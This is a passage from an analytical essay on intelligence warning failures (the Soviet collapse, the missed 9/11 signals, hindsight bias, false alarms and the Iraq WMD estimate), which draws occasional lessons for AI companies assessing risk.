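Berkowitz separates three tasks that people tend to conflate when they argue about the Soviet collapse. Analysts had to notice, five to ten years ahead, that the Soviet system was in decline. One to five years ahead, they had to see how the decline could turn into a crisis that broke the system. In the last year, they had to warn that collapse was near. The distinction is useful for AI risk because an assessor can be right that a safeguard is weakening without knowing when it will fail.

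The agencies noticed the Soviet economy's decline early. In July 1977 the CIA reported that the economy would face serious strains over the next decade, because it had grown by adding workers and capital and was running out of both. In a 1985 estimate, which Berkowitz and Richelson quote in the National Interest, the agencies put average annual growth at 5.3 per cent in the late 1960s, 3.7 per cent in the early 1970s, 2.6 per cent in the late 1970s and 1.6 per cent from 1979 to 1982. The exact figures may have been off, but the agencies were right that growth was slowing.

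CIA analysts also saw that the trouble was more than economic. In the early 1980s they described a vicious circle in which low productivity held back the economy, the poor economy made people cynical, and cynical people worked less. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave less weight to Soviet weakness and took the continuing military build-up as a sign that Moscow would try to outpace the United States whatever the cost. But by the late 1970s both agencies agreed that the economy was slowing.

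### Seeing that it could break

The agencies took much longer to conclude that the decline might bring down the system. In the 1985 estimate they wrote that over the next five years, "and for the foreseeable future", the country's troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's political control. Berkowitz and Richelson point out that the Soviet Union lasted beyond those five years. This defence is too generous, because the phrase about the foreseeable future has no five-year limit, and when the five years ended in November 1990, the same agencies were writing that the old communist order was in its death throes.

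In *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, a collection the CIA's History Staff prepared in 1999, Fischer quotes what MacEachin told Congress in late 1988. MacEachin admitted that the CIA had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressure for political transformation might be building. He added that if such a study had existed, the agency could never have published it, and "people would have been calling for my head". This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that the record contradicts the critics. It also suggests that analysts could censor themselves on the Soviet Union without being ordered to.

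Within a few months the CIA was producing that kind of study. The CIA's *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989), published in April, opens with the judgment that the Soviet Union was less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges of the 1930s. It said that fear and anger among the Soviet elite might lead to a coup, Gorbachev's legal removal or his assassination. Berkowitz quotes this paper as "the 1989 NIE" (that year's National Intelligence Estimate), but his own footnote identifies it as the work of the CIA alone. The mistake gives the other agencies too much credit, because the estimate they agreed on that year was much calmer.

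In September, the CIA's *Gorbachev's Domestic Gambles and Instability in the USSR* (1989) predicted more strikes, mass demonstrations and violence, mostly region by region. It gave high odds that unrest would create strong pressure for a crackdown, perhaps within six months. It described a violent confrontation with the Baltic republics as likely unless Gorbachev could arrange a special status for them. If he failed to stabilise the state's finances and create a market economy, it said, the country would probably head towards revolution, a hard-right takeover or "Ottomanization", meaning growing backwardness while the republics gradually broke away.

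Much of this came true. Soviet troops killed demonstrators in Lithuania and Latvia in January 1991, and by the end of that year all the republics had left the Soviet Union. But the paper seems to predict a slower process, since it defines the long term as 10 to 25 years and describes Gorbachev's power as secure for the time being.

The agencies' joint estimate of November 1989, *The Soviet System in Crisis*, covered the next two years. Most of the analysts expected Gorbachev to stay on course and the turmoil to remain manageable without repression severe enough to derail reform. They thought concessions and warnings would probably weaken the Baltic drive for independence. They described a massive crackdown as a less likely alternative.

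John Helgerson, the CIA's Deputy Director for Intelligence, disagreed. He saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would progressively lose control within the two years if he held on to power and refrained from repression. By the end of that period, a coup had failed, the Baltic republics were independent and Gorbachev had about five weeks left in office. Helgerson's dissent was far closer to what happened than the consensus was, though he did not predict that the country would cease to exist.

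A year later the other agencies agreed with the CIA. According to Berkowitz and Richelson, they declared in the November 1990 estimate that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished". The CIA had recognised the danger more than two years before the Soviet collapse, when, as Fischer notes, critical assessments of Gorbachev were rare in the press and academic journals. That is a respectable record, although the recognition came four years into his rule.

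### Saying when

The November 1990 estimate gave rough probabilities for four scenarios over the next year. The drafters put the chance of further deterioration short of anarchy at close to even, and expected that in this scenario what remained of the old order would keep the system from disintegrating. They gave anarchy, military intervention and real progress about one chance in five each, or less, and considered a coup much less likely than military intervention in general. The coup came nine months later. One event cannot show that a low probability was wrong, but no reader of these odds would have prepared for a coup first.

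The CIA's best forecast came on 25 April 1991 in "The Soviet Cauldron", a memo by George Kolt, MacEachin's successor at the Office of Soviet Analysis. Kolt noted that military and KGB leaders were preparing to use force in politics, and that some 50,000 troops had moved smoothly into Moscow on 28 March. He wrote that a coup would begin there with the arrest or killing of Yeltsin and other democrats, and that its leaders would set up a committee of national salvation. He thought even short-term success was far from assured, because the plotters could count on only a limited number of troops and the democrats would probably not give up.

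Four months later the hardliners formed such a committee and failed for much the same reasons, although they never managed to arrest Yeltsin. But Kolt gave no date for a coup. With or without one, he expected the country to turn into a few independent states and a confederation of the rest by the end of the decade, "if not earlier", and it broke up only eight months after he wrote.

The joint estimates lagged even further behind events. In June 1991 the agencies thought a revolution would probably remove the Communist Party from power within five years, and it did so within six months. In September, after the coup, they rated disintegration the least likely of three outcomes for the coming year, but the union dissolved three months later. Fischer calls that estimate both right and wrong, because its drafters had also declared the old system dead and expected some republics to leave. In general,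 he finds that the agencies often anticipated what would happen but misjudged how long it would take.

MacEachin replies that nobody could have known the timing, because it depended on when the previous leader died, who succeeded him, and decisions that Gorbachev himself could not have foreseen making when he took office. This is a good argument against expecting the CIA to predict a date. He adds that conditions made it inevitable that "something would happen", and that the CIA had clearly reported this. Hardly any course of events could have proved that forecast wrong, so the agency deserves little credit for it.

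### Warned and still surprised

*Watching the Bear*, the CIA's volume from a conference it held on its Soviet analysis, judges that analysis good to excellent, with significant shortcomings. The participants treated the analysis's influence on policy as a separate question. They were right to, because some of the officials who received the warnings did not feel warned.

Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, told Berkowitz and Richelson that he recalled no warnings precise enough to act on, and that if there had been any, they were "lost in the fog" of everything else that crossed his desk. His deputy, Robert Gates, remembered sending Bush a memo in the summer of 1990 that passed on the CIA's warnings and called Gorbachev a Soviet Moses, who would lead his people towards the promised land but not reach it himself. Some of the National Security Council's middle-ranking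 staff knew how pessimistic the CIA was, but officials who had less contact with the analysts did not.

The agencies presented their views in a way that made the pessimism easy to miss. The opening page of the November 1989 estimate stated that Gorbachev's position appeared "relatively secure". A parenthesis at the bottom mentioned that the CIA's deputy director disagreed, but the reasons appeared only at the end of the key judgments. The CIA had described its September paper as speculative, and a busy reader could reasonably prefer an estimate that several agencies had agreed on.

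Others discounted the message because they distrusted its source. The National Security Council had asked for "The Soviet Cauldron", but by one account that Fischer cites, the council dismissed the paper's conclusions as biased towards Yeltsin.

On 17 August 1991, the day before the plotters moved, Gates handed Bush a daily brief in which the CIA wrote of a growing danger that hardliners would "precipitate large-scale violence". Gates considered this a warning because the treaty was due to be signed on 20 August, which left the hardliners little time to act. Bush remembered the brief as containing no specific information on what might happen or when. Berkowitz observes that the two men agree on the facts and differ only on what counts as a warning. To satisfy Bush, the CIA would have needed a source among the plotters, and even Gorbachev didn't have one. The brief also warned only of a coup,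 not that the Soviet Union was about to dissolve.

Berkowitz concludes that leaders mostly blindside themselves. MacEachin blames communication between the CIA and its readers, which he considers poor at best and at times not working at all. Both explanations are convenient for the analysts, who chose how to hedge their reports and what order to put the pages in. But officials also had reasons to stay with Gorbachev even if they fully believed the reports. He was still making concessions on arms control and Germany, and some of them wanted to get as much as possible "before the window closed". They also feared that abandoning him would bring on a successful coup. When analysts urged the White House to move towards Yeltsin, Scowcroft said, "I didn't know what that meant."

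## Why were the signs before 9/11 not put together?

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist group, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had taken an interest in both men in January 2000. Within days it knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, and by March it knew that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have them put on a watchlist until eighteen days before the attacks.

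Before 9/11, the facts were scattered and nobody had the job of assembling them, whereas the analysts on Iran had most of the facts but misread them because of a bad assumption. Rules against sharing information kept some of the facts apart, partly because the people applying the rules had misunderstood them. But many officers who were free to act on what they read didn't see that it mattered.

### Who knew about the two men

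In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several suspected terrorists, including a "Khalid" and a "Nawaf", were planning to travel to Malaysia. Its staff suspected that the men were plotting something, but didn't think it was their job to identify them.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) gives the most detailed account of what the CIA did next. Its investigators had computer records of who had opened which message, and for how long. In the first days of January 2000, CIA officers overseas reported that Mihdhar had a multiple-entry US visa and had named New York as his destination. On the morning of 5 January, an FBI officer on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit drafted a message to tell the FBI this. That afternoon a CIA colleague added a note to "hold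 off" for now, citing the unit's deputy chief. Eight days later the FBI officer asked the deputy chief whether the message was "a no go" or needed rewriting. The investigators found no reply, and the CIA never sent the message.

Also on 5 January, another officer in the unit cabled colleagues that the FBI already had Mihdhar's travel documents. Years later she could not remember who had received them or how, and the investigators could not establish whether anyone had. But people who read her cable had good reason to think that the FBI knew. The CIA did brief the FBI on the Malaysian meeting, and on 6 January the FBI's director received a short note about Mihdhar that left out the visa.

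On 8 January the men flew on to Bangkok. CIA officers there did not read the cables about them until about 16 hours after the men reached Thailand, and by then the men had disappeared. On 5 March an overseas station reported that Hazmi had left Bangkok on 15 January on a flight to Los Angeles. The cable's subject line referred only to the "Identification of Possible UBL Associates" (UBL was the CIA's abbreviation for bin Laden), and the line for required action read "None, FYI". The next day another station noted the travel with interest. Fourteen officers in the bin Laden unit, several of them managers, opened at least one of these two cables within a week. When the investigators asked, none of the unit's officers recalled reading them. Nobody claims to have told the FBI about Hazmi's flight.

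Between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel, according to the report's summary. The body of the report gives that as the number who opened each cable, so the total may have been higher. The readers included FBI officers on loan to the CIA, two of whom opened a cable that mentioned the visa, so it is too simple to say that only the CIA knew.

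### When the FBI was told, and what the delay cost

Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000. That October al-Qaeda bombed an American warship, the USS Cole, in Yemen. In January 2001 an informant whom the CIA and FBI handled jointly looked at a photograph from the Malaysian meeting and picked out Khallad, one of the men behind the bombing. He had mistaken Hazmi for Khallad, but the CIA did not know that, and although it now had a stronger reason to look for Mihdhar, it did not do so. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its 2004 report, explains how the FBI did not learn of the identification. The informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate for his FBI colleague, who was also his friend. The FBI agent later received the CIA's formal reports, but the identification appeared only in internal cables.

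In May 2001 a CIA officer working at the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reviewed the old cables and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was worried about Southeast Asia and did not ask whether the men were in the United States. In July he pressed the bin Laden unit to look at the Malaysian meeting again. A branch chief there complained that this was "ridiculous" and that she was sick of his second-guessing. John asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the unit, to do the work in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Los Angeles and immediately understood what it meant. The next day, immigration officials told her that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July. The CIA formally notified the FBI on 23 August.

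An FBI analyst, "Jane", asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but labelled the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to act. The office assigned it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel named on Mihdhar's entry form, and on 11 September he sent a request to the Los Angeles office. Mihdhar and his fellow hijacker Nawaf al-Hazmi had been using their real names, and in 2000 they had lodged with an FBI informant in San Diego. According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), the agent who handled this informant learned the lodgers' first names but did not ask for more information about them.

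The CIA Office of Inspector General thought that a watchlist entry in January 2000 could have kept Mihdhar out of the country, and that one as late as mid-May 2001 could have prevented his return. But al-Qaeda might have replaced him or gone ahead with one man fewer. Surveillance of Mihdhar and Hazmi had more potential, because it might have led to the flight training, the money and the other hijackers. The 9/11 Commission said the FBI could also have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and that their detention alone could have derailed the plan. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General declined to say whether better work would have prevented the attacks. Because of the delay, the government lost a real chance of stopping them, but nobody can say how large that chance was.

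### What kept the pieces apart

The best-known obstacle was "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. A 1978 law lets the government wiretap suspected foreign agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. To stop prosecutors from using the law to get around that requirement, the Justice Department issued procedures in 1995 that restricted what intelligence investigators could share with criminal investigators.

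Jane twice kept information about Mihdhar from the FBI's Cole investigators because of the wall. On 11 June 2001 she met them in New York and showed them photographs from Malaysia. She held back NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that the agents would have recognised from an earlier case, because the reports carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. In August she told one of the same agents that he could not join the search for Mihdhar and had to destroy his copy of the request. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission concluded that Jane had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already approved giving him its information.

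The need-to-know habit also kept information from being shared at the same June meeting. A CIA analyst, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, but nobody asked him and he didn't volunteer it. He said later that he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed that he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar got a new visa.

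People also can't request information they don't know exists. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that even experienced FBI agents didn't understand how the CIA reported intelligence. The FBI agent in the joint informant's case believed the CIA's formal reports contained everything the informant had said. The FBI's equipment made information even harder to share. Its computer system did not notify people when a colleague addressed a document to them, and in New York a squad of up to 25 people shared one secure telephone.

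It was also unclear whose job it was to pass information on. Many CIA officers thought that the FBI staff on loan to them were there to keep the FBI informed, but most of those staff thought they were doing ordinary CIA work, and nobody had written their duties down. CIA officers disagreed about who should nominate suspects for the watchlist. Some thought it was the job of the overseas station that collected the information, some the agency's Counterterrorist Center, and some the staff on loan. Because 50 people read the information and none was named as responsible for it, each could assume that somebody else had dealt with it. This could happen in any organisation that copies its warnings to many people, including an AI company, even without a secrecy rule.

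Finally, no one was responsible for putting all the evidence together. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed planned the attacks, but American prosecutors had indicted him in 1996 over an earlier plot, so the CIA assigned his case to a branch that hunted fugitives and did no analysis. In June 2001 a source said that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States for bin Laden. On 28 August a cable gave his nickname as Mukhtar. The CIA had been studying a "Mukhtar" who seemed to be planning attacks since April, but nobody made the connection. The 9/11 Commission describes a similar gap between agencies, with US foreign intelligence agencies watching for attacks overseas, domestic agencies waiting for evidence of cells already in the country, and no one looking for foreigners coming in to attack.

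### Overload and plain error

Some of what looks like stovepiping happened because officers had too much to read. In March 2000 the bin Laden unit received an average of 534 cables a day. On Monday 6 March its five key officers each opened between 160 and 219 documents. The unit's chief had one of the two cables about Los Angeles open for six seconds and never opened the other.

The CIA Office of Inspector General did not accept this as a full explanation. Four officers had kept one cable open for an average of 21 seconds and the other for an average of 73 seconds, and the investigators found that they could read the text themselves in about that time. But unlike the officers, the investigators knew which sentence to look for, so the test probably makes the task look easier than it was.

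Other mistakes had little to do with secrecy or workload. In December 2000 the officer in charge of the Malaysian case, who had little or no experience of running operations, wrote that Mihdhar had disappeared in Malaysia, although the cables placed him in Thailand. In August 2001 Jane and Mary found no record that Hazmi had left the United States, but assumed that he had.

The unit could share information when it saw a reason to. It sent 1,018 formal reports between January 1998 and 10 September 2001, most of them to the FBI. In the same weeks that it failed to report Mihdhar's visa, it sent the FBI four reports about another suspected associate who was travelling to Las Vegas and the people around him. The same rules, computers and workload applied to both cases. Congress's Joint Inquiry, the first large investigation of the attacks, had suggested that the CIA held information back on purpose.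 The inspector general's team disagreed and attributed the failure to "not comprehending the importance of the information". One officer who commented on the draft insisted that the two men had received exactly the attention they deserved, given what was then known.

### Phoenix and Minneapolis

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and New York that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, get to know their staff, discuss his theory with other agencies, and seek visa information on the schools' applicants. Before the attacks, headquarters did none of this, and the managers named as recipients did not see the memo. The agent was thinking of bombs on planes rather than suicide pilots. The 9/11 Commission doubts that prompt action would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI take the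 next case more seriously.

That case began in mid-August in Minneapolis, where Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying, was paying to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The local FBI agents wanted to search his laptop under the 1978 law, which required them to link him to a foreign power, but headquarters thought the evidence was too thin. When headquarters complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up", a supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. An al-Qaeda prisoner already cooperating with the FBI could have supplied the missing link. He later recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps, but nobody had asked him earlier. The British learned on 13 September that Moussaoui had trained in Afghanistan and passed this on the same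 day.

### A general alarm

The government had many warnings in the summer of 2001. Between 20 January and 10 September, the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's morning digest for the president, carried more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden. A briefing to top officials on 30 June had the headline "Bin Ladin Planning High-Profile Attacks".

The specific reports concerned targets abroad, where officials acted. The State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and operations against suspected cells involved 20 countries. The government did very little at home. On 5 July the CIA briefed officials from several domestic agencies, who came away believing they could not send advisories to their field offices. The aviation authority issued notices that mostly urged airlines to "exercise prudence". No one told the domestic agencies what to do, and unlike those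 working overseas, they had no plan of their own.

President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. On 6 August the CIA answered with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the first of that year's articles on bin Laden or al-Qaeda to focus on an attack there. Most of its evidence dated from 1997 to 1999. It mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks" and a recent call to an embassy about a group planning attacks in the United States with explosives. But it named no plotter, date or flight, and left out the June report about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's recruits. According to the article, the FBI had about 70 related investigations under way, which Bush remembered finding heartening. He described the article as historical, and no meeting of the National Security Council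 followed.

Critics often cite the title of the August 6, 2001 President's Daily Brief article, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US," as proof that the president had been warned. The article did warn him about who wanted to attack and roughly where. But it left readers to work out what to do, and they could fairly have concluded that the FBI was already doing what was needed.

### Was organisation to blame?

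The Commission sorted the failures under four headings: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Under policy, it found that neither President Clinton nor President Bush had treated al-Qaeda as a threat that justified anything like the later invasion of Afghanistan. Under capabilities, it argued that the government still relied on Cold War tools. Management covered the failures to share information and to assign duties across agencies.

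Imagination is the most contested of the four headings. *Foresight — and Hindsight*, the chapter that sets them out, notes that the Counterterrorist Center never drew up telltale signs of an attack with aircraft, such as suspected terrorists training to fly large jets, so no one was looking for reports like those from Phoenix and Minneapolis. The Joint Inquiry had found 12 earlier reports of plans to use aircraft as weapons. The CIA Office of Inspector General accepted only eight of them, two of which concerned states, and noted that they were scattered over seven years. One analyst described the reports as 12 among thousands. Two academic journals on terrorism had published nothing on the idea since 1998. The inspector general's team still thought that the analysts could reasonably have written an assessment of the idea.

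In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart puts most of the blame on how the agencies were organised. She examined a dozen unclassified studies from the decade before the attacks, which made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies and the FBI. Nobody acted on 268 of them (79 per cent). She also counts 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, and argues that they failed each time because of their structure, incentives and culture. The lack of action on the recommendations is strong evidence that the agencies resisted reform, but weaker evidence that reform would have stopped the attacks, since many of the proposals had little to do with finding the two hijackers in San Diego.

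In *Good Literature and Bad History* (2006), Paul Pillar, a deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center in the late 1990s, argues that the 9/11 Commission played down years of strategic warnings from intelligence officers, and so made the case for reorganisation look stronger than it was. Congress had reorganised the agencies in 2004, within months of the Commission's report. Richard Posner, a federal judge, similarly thought that the Commission's own narrative did not support its plan to centralise intelligence.

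Pillar was defending his former colleagues, and the record only partly supports him. In 1995 the agencies did write a National Intelligence Estimate on the danger of terrorism against the United States, and they updated it two years later. George Tenet, the CIA's director, maintained that by the late 1990s senior officials were so involved that another estimate would have added little. But when the CIA Office of Inspector General asked three former senior analysts and managers to review the agency's work from 1998 to 2001, they found no comprehensive assessment of al-Qaeda and nothing that put the threats of 2001 in context.

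Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), doubts that more assessments of that kind would have helped. He compared surprise attacks with attacks that intelligence helped prevent, and found that broad warnings were common before the failures too. The successes depended on precise, tactical warning and on leaders receptive to it. The summer of 2001 fits this pattern well, since officials closed an embassy over a specific threat but airport checkpoints stayed the same despite a far graver, vaguer one.

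Moussaoui's arrest shows why precise information may not be enough. On 23 August Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", which covered Moussaoui's 747 training, his cash payment and his arrest. Tenet saw no link to al-Qaeda, considered it the FBI's case, and did not raise it with the White House. Another manager recalled that when senior CIA officers first heard about Moussaoui, they laughed and seemed to wonder why anyone was telling them.

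## What can post-mortems prove, and do their lessons carry over to AI companies?

It is hard for people reading about Moussaoui's arrest today to understand why CIA officers laughed, because readers know what happened next and the officers did not. Anyone who reads or writes a post-mortem (an inquiry after the event into why a judgment was wrong or a warning was missing) has the same hindsight. Before applying the lessons of post-mortems to AI companies, we should ask how much a post-mortem can establish.

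### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what led up to it. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence saying which of the four outcomes had happened, and for most of them that sentence was false.

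Students who saw only the passage gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average. Those who were also told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent, even though they too had to judge from the passage. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

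They also changed their minds about which facts mattered. The passage mentioned that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One group of students rated the relevance of this fact 4.28 on a seven-point scale when they did not know the outcome and 5.78 when they thought the British had won. Inquiries often make this kind of judgment, for example when they pick out the Phoenix memo as important.

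In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. On average this barely helped, and the shift was still 9.2 points, though it was uneven and practically disappeared for the British victory. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, which is close to what an investigator does when judging an analyst. The shift was 8.7 points.

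Memory is unreliable in the same way. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the trips. Afterwards, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An officer who tells an inquiry that he was worried all along may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

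Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks them, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a substantial difference of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), the pooled difference among 431 Brazilians was only 0.12. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which means that knowing the outcome explained about 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

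Hindsight bias is therefore probably real but often small, and mentioning it is not enough to dismiss a post-mortem. It casts most doubt on claims that an event was likely or that a particular warning should have stood out. It matters less for findings readers can check against what analysts wrote at the time, such as their repeated forecast that the Shah would crack down if things got worse.

### Signals and noise

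In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the advantage that hindsight gives investigators. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for months before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii in 1941. Wohlstetter called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". Some of the noise pointed plausibly to a Japanese move in Southeast Asia or against the Soviet Union. Fischhoff quotes her remark that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear".

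Jervis makes the same objection to the complaint that nobody "connected the dots" before 9/11. There are countless dots, and people can connect them in many ways. Reports of a few Arab men at flying schools, with no obvious prospect of work as pilots, look glaring now. If the attackers had used trucks full of chemicals, Jervis is sure that investigators would have found equally glaring reports about truck-driving schools.

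He doesn't produce any such reports, so this is a reasonable guess. It is also a better excuse for some of the mistakes before 9/11 than for others. The Phoenix memo was one theory among many, but the CIA had already picked out Hazmi and Mihdhar as suspected terrorists and was following them when it failed to tell the FBI where they were going.

### Studying only the failures

Most post-mortems look only at failures, so they can't show that a habit leads to failure. An investigator would also have to show that the habit is less common when things go well. Jervis points out that oxygen was present at every intelligence failure and caused none of them. He also suspects that analysts agree with each other about as much when they are right as when they are wrong.

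The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how misleading this can be. The night before the launch, engineers and managers argued about whether cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. They looked at the earlier flights with damaged seals. Some had been in warm weather and some in cold, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

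Some explanations of the Iranian case have the same problem. The CIA's thin coverage of Iran can't fully explain the failure, because the agency covered most countries just as thinly and most of them did not surprise it.

Comparisons within a single case can partly make up for this. For example, comparing the CIA's analysts with the State Department's counted against the idea that policy drove the estimates on Iran. Jervis also wants the agencies to hold post-mortems on successes, false alarms and ordinary work. They have rarely done so, and he notes that they almost always neglect false alarms.

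### Each cure creates a new error

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that nobody can abolish intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, the people judging it are ambivalent, and reforms weaken after a few years. He thought the usual remedies were either impractical or created new problems while solving old ones. For example, having rival experts argue each side of a question strengthens the bad arguments along with the good ones, and a leader who isn't an expert may not be able to tell them apart.

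Two crises a year apart show how the lesson of one intelligence failure can make another more likely. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, officials disregarded the warning signs because finished intelligence assessments had played down the chance of war. After the Cyprus crisis of 1974, a Senate committee complained that officials had paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. An official who had learned from 1973 to rely less on finished analysis would have been more likely to make the mistake the committee described, and vice versa.

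Reorganisation did not seem to prevent failures reliably either. Betts reviewed reforms proposed for Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war, such as a central evaluation unit and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. The Americans already had an equivalent of each, and the war had surprised them too.

Betts argues convincingly that some failures will always happen, but his argument doesn't establish how many. Jervis suggests judging intelligence by something like a batting average in baseball, where even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. A reform that raised the average would be worthwhile even if failures continued. But it would be hard to tell whether it had worked, because nobody has a good count of failures or successes.

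### The price of more warnings

Warning more readily, the most obvious response to a missed warning, can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that 1 regime in 100 falls in a given year, and that an agency's method flags 80 per cent of the regimes that fall and 10 per cent of those that survive. Out of 1,000 regimes, it will flag 8 of the 10 that fall and 99 of the 990 that survive. Only 8 of its 107 warnings, or about one in thirteen, will be right.

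The method is still useful. A regime with a warning is more than seven times as likely to fall as the average regime, and a regime without one has only about 1 chance in 450 of falling. A warning would be a good reason to look harder at a country but a poor one for abandoning an ally. Making the method more sensitive would hardly help, since even if it caught every fall, only 10 warnings in 109 would be right. Cutting the share of stable regimes it wrongly flags from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would help far more, because nearly half the warnings would then be right.

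An analyst who never gave a warning would be correct on 990 of the 1,000 regimes, while this method is correct on only 899. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and who boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

A post-mortem on the ten regimes that fell would probably report that the agency had warnings about eight of them and ignored them. It would leave out the 99 false alarms, although they would be the main reason officials had stopped listening. Something like this happened in Israel. According to Betts, the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Betts's source is a private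 communication from a scholar of the war, so the evidence is thin, but it is what one would expect.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If analysts predict an attack and the attacker cancels because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction turns out wrong.

### An alarm that was false

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no active programmes. The Iranian and Iraqi estimates were wrong in opposite directions, so recommending more alarm, or less, guards against only one kind of mistake.

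Part of the error on Iraq came from learning the lessons of earlier failures too well. Jervis recounts that after the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies were dismayed to find how badly they had underestimated the Iraqi weapons programmes, and were determined not to be fooled again. In 1998 a commission criticised them for assuming that countries could not adapt goods ostensibly bought for other purposes. When Iraq secretly bought aluminium tubes a few years later, most of the agencies decided they were for enriching uranium, but they were actually parts for artillery rockets.

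The analysts' reasoning had much the same flaw as the reasoning about the Shah, in that they explained away evidence that should have made them doubt. They believed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, so when searches found nothing, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. A CIA memo said that years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors for biological weapons units "indicate they are well hidden". The empty sites alarmed the analysts, whereas on Iran the Shah's restraint had reassured them.

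Jervis argues that the analysts should have asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had these weapons programmes. A country enriching uranium needs many centrifuge parts besides tubes, and there was no evidence that Iraq was seeking them. Mobile laboratories for biological weapons need safety measures, which were also missing. A lack of evidence counts strongly against a claim only when the claim implies that the evidence should be there.

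Jervis nevertheless thinks that careful analysts would have concluded that Iraq probably had such weapons, but with much less confidence. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and was obstructing the inspectors, and as far as Jervis could tell, even the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed the weapons existed. Whether political pressure also affected the estimate is a separate dispute. His argument is persuasive for October 2002 but less so for the following winter, when the inspectors were back in Iraq and finding nothing, and the agencies did not reassess their judgment.

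### Surprises that nobody could have prevented

Some events may surprise everyone, however good the analysts are. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argued that revolutions are such events because people living under a repressive government hide what they think. Someone who hates the government may praise it in public because protesting is dangerous, though the danger falls as more people protest. In Kuran's model, each person joins in once the share of the population protesting reaches that person's threshold.

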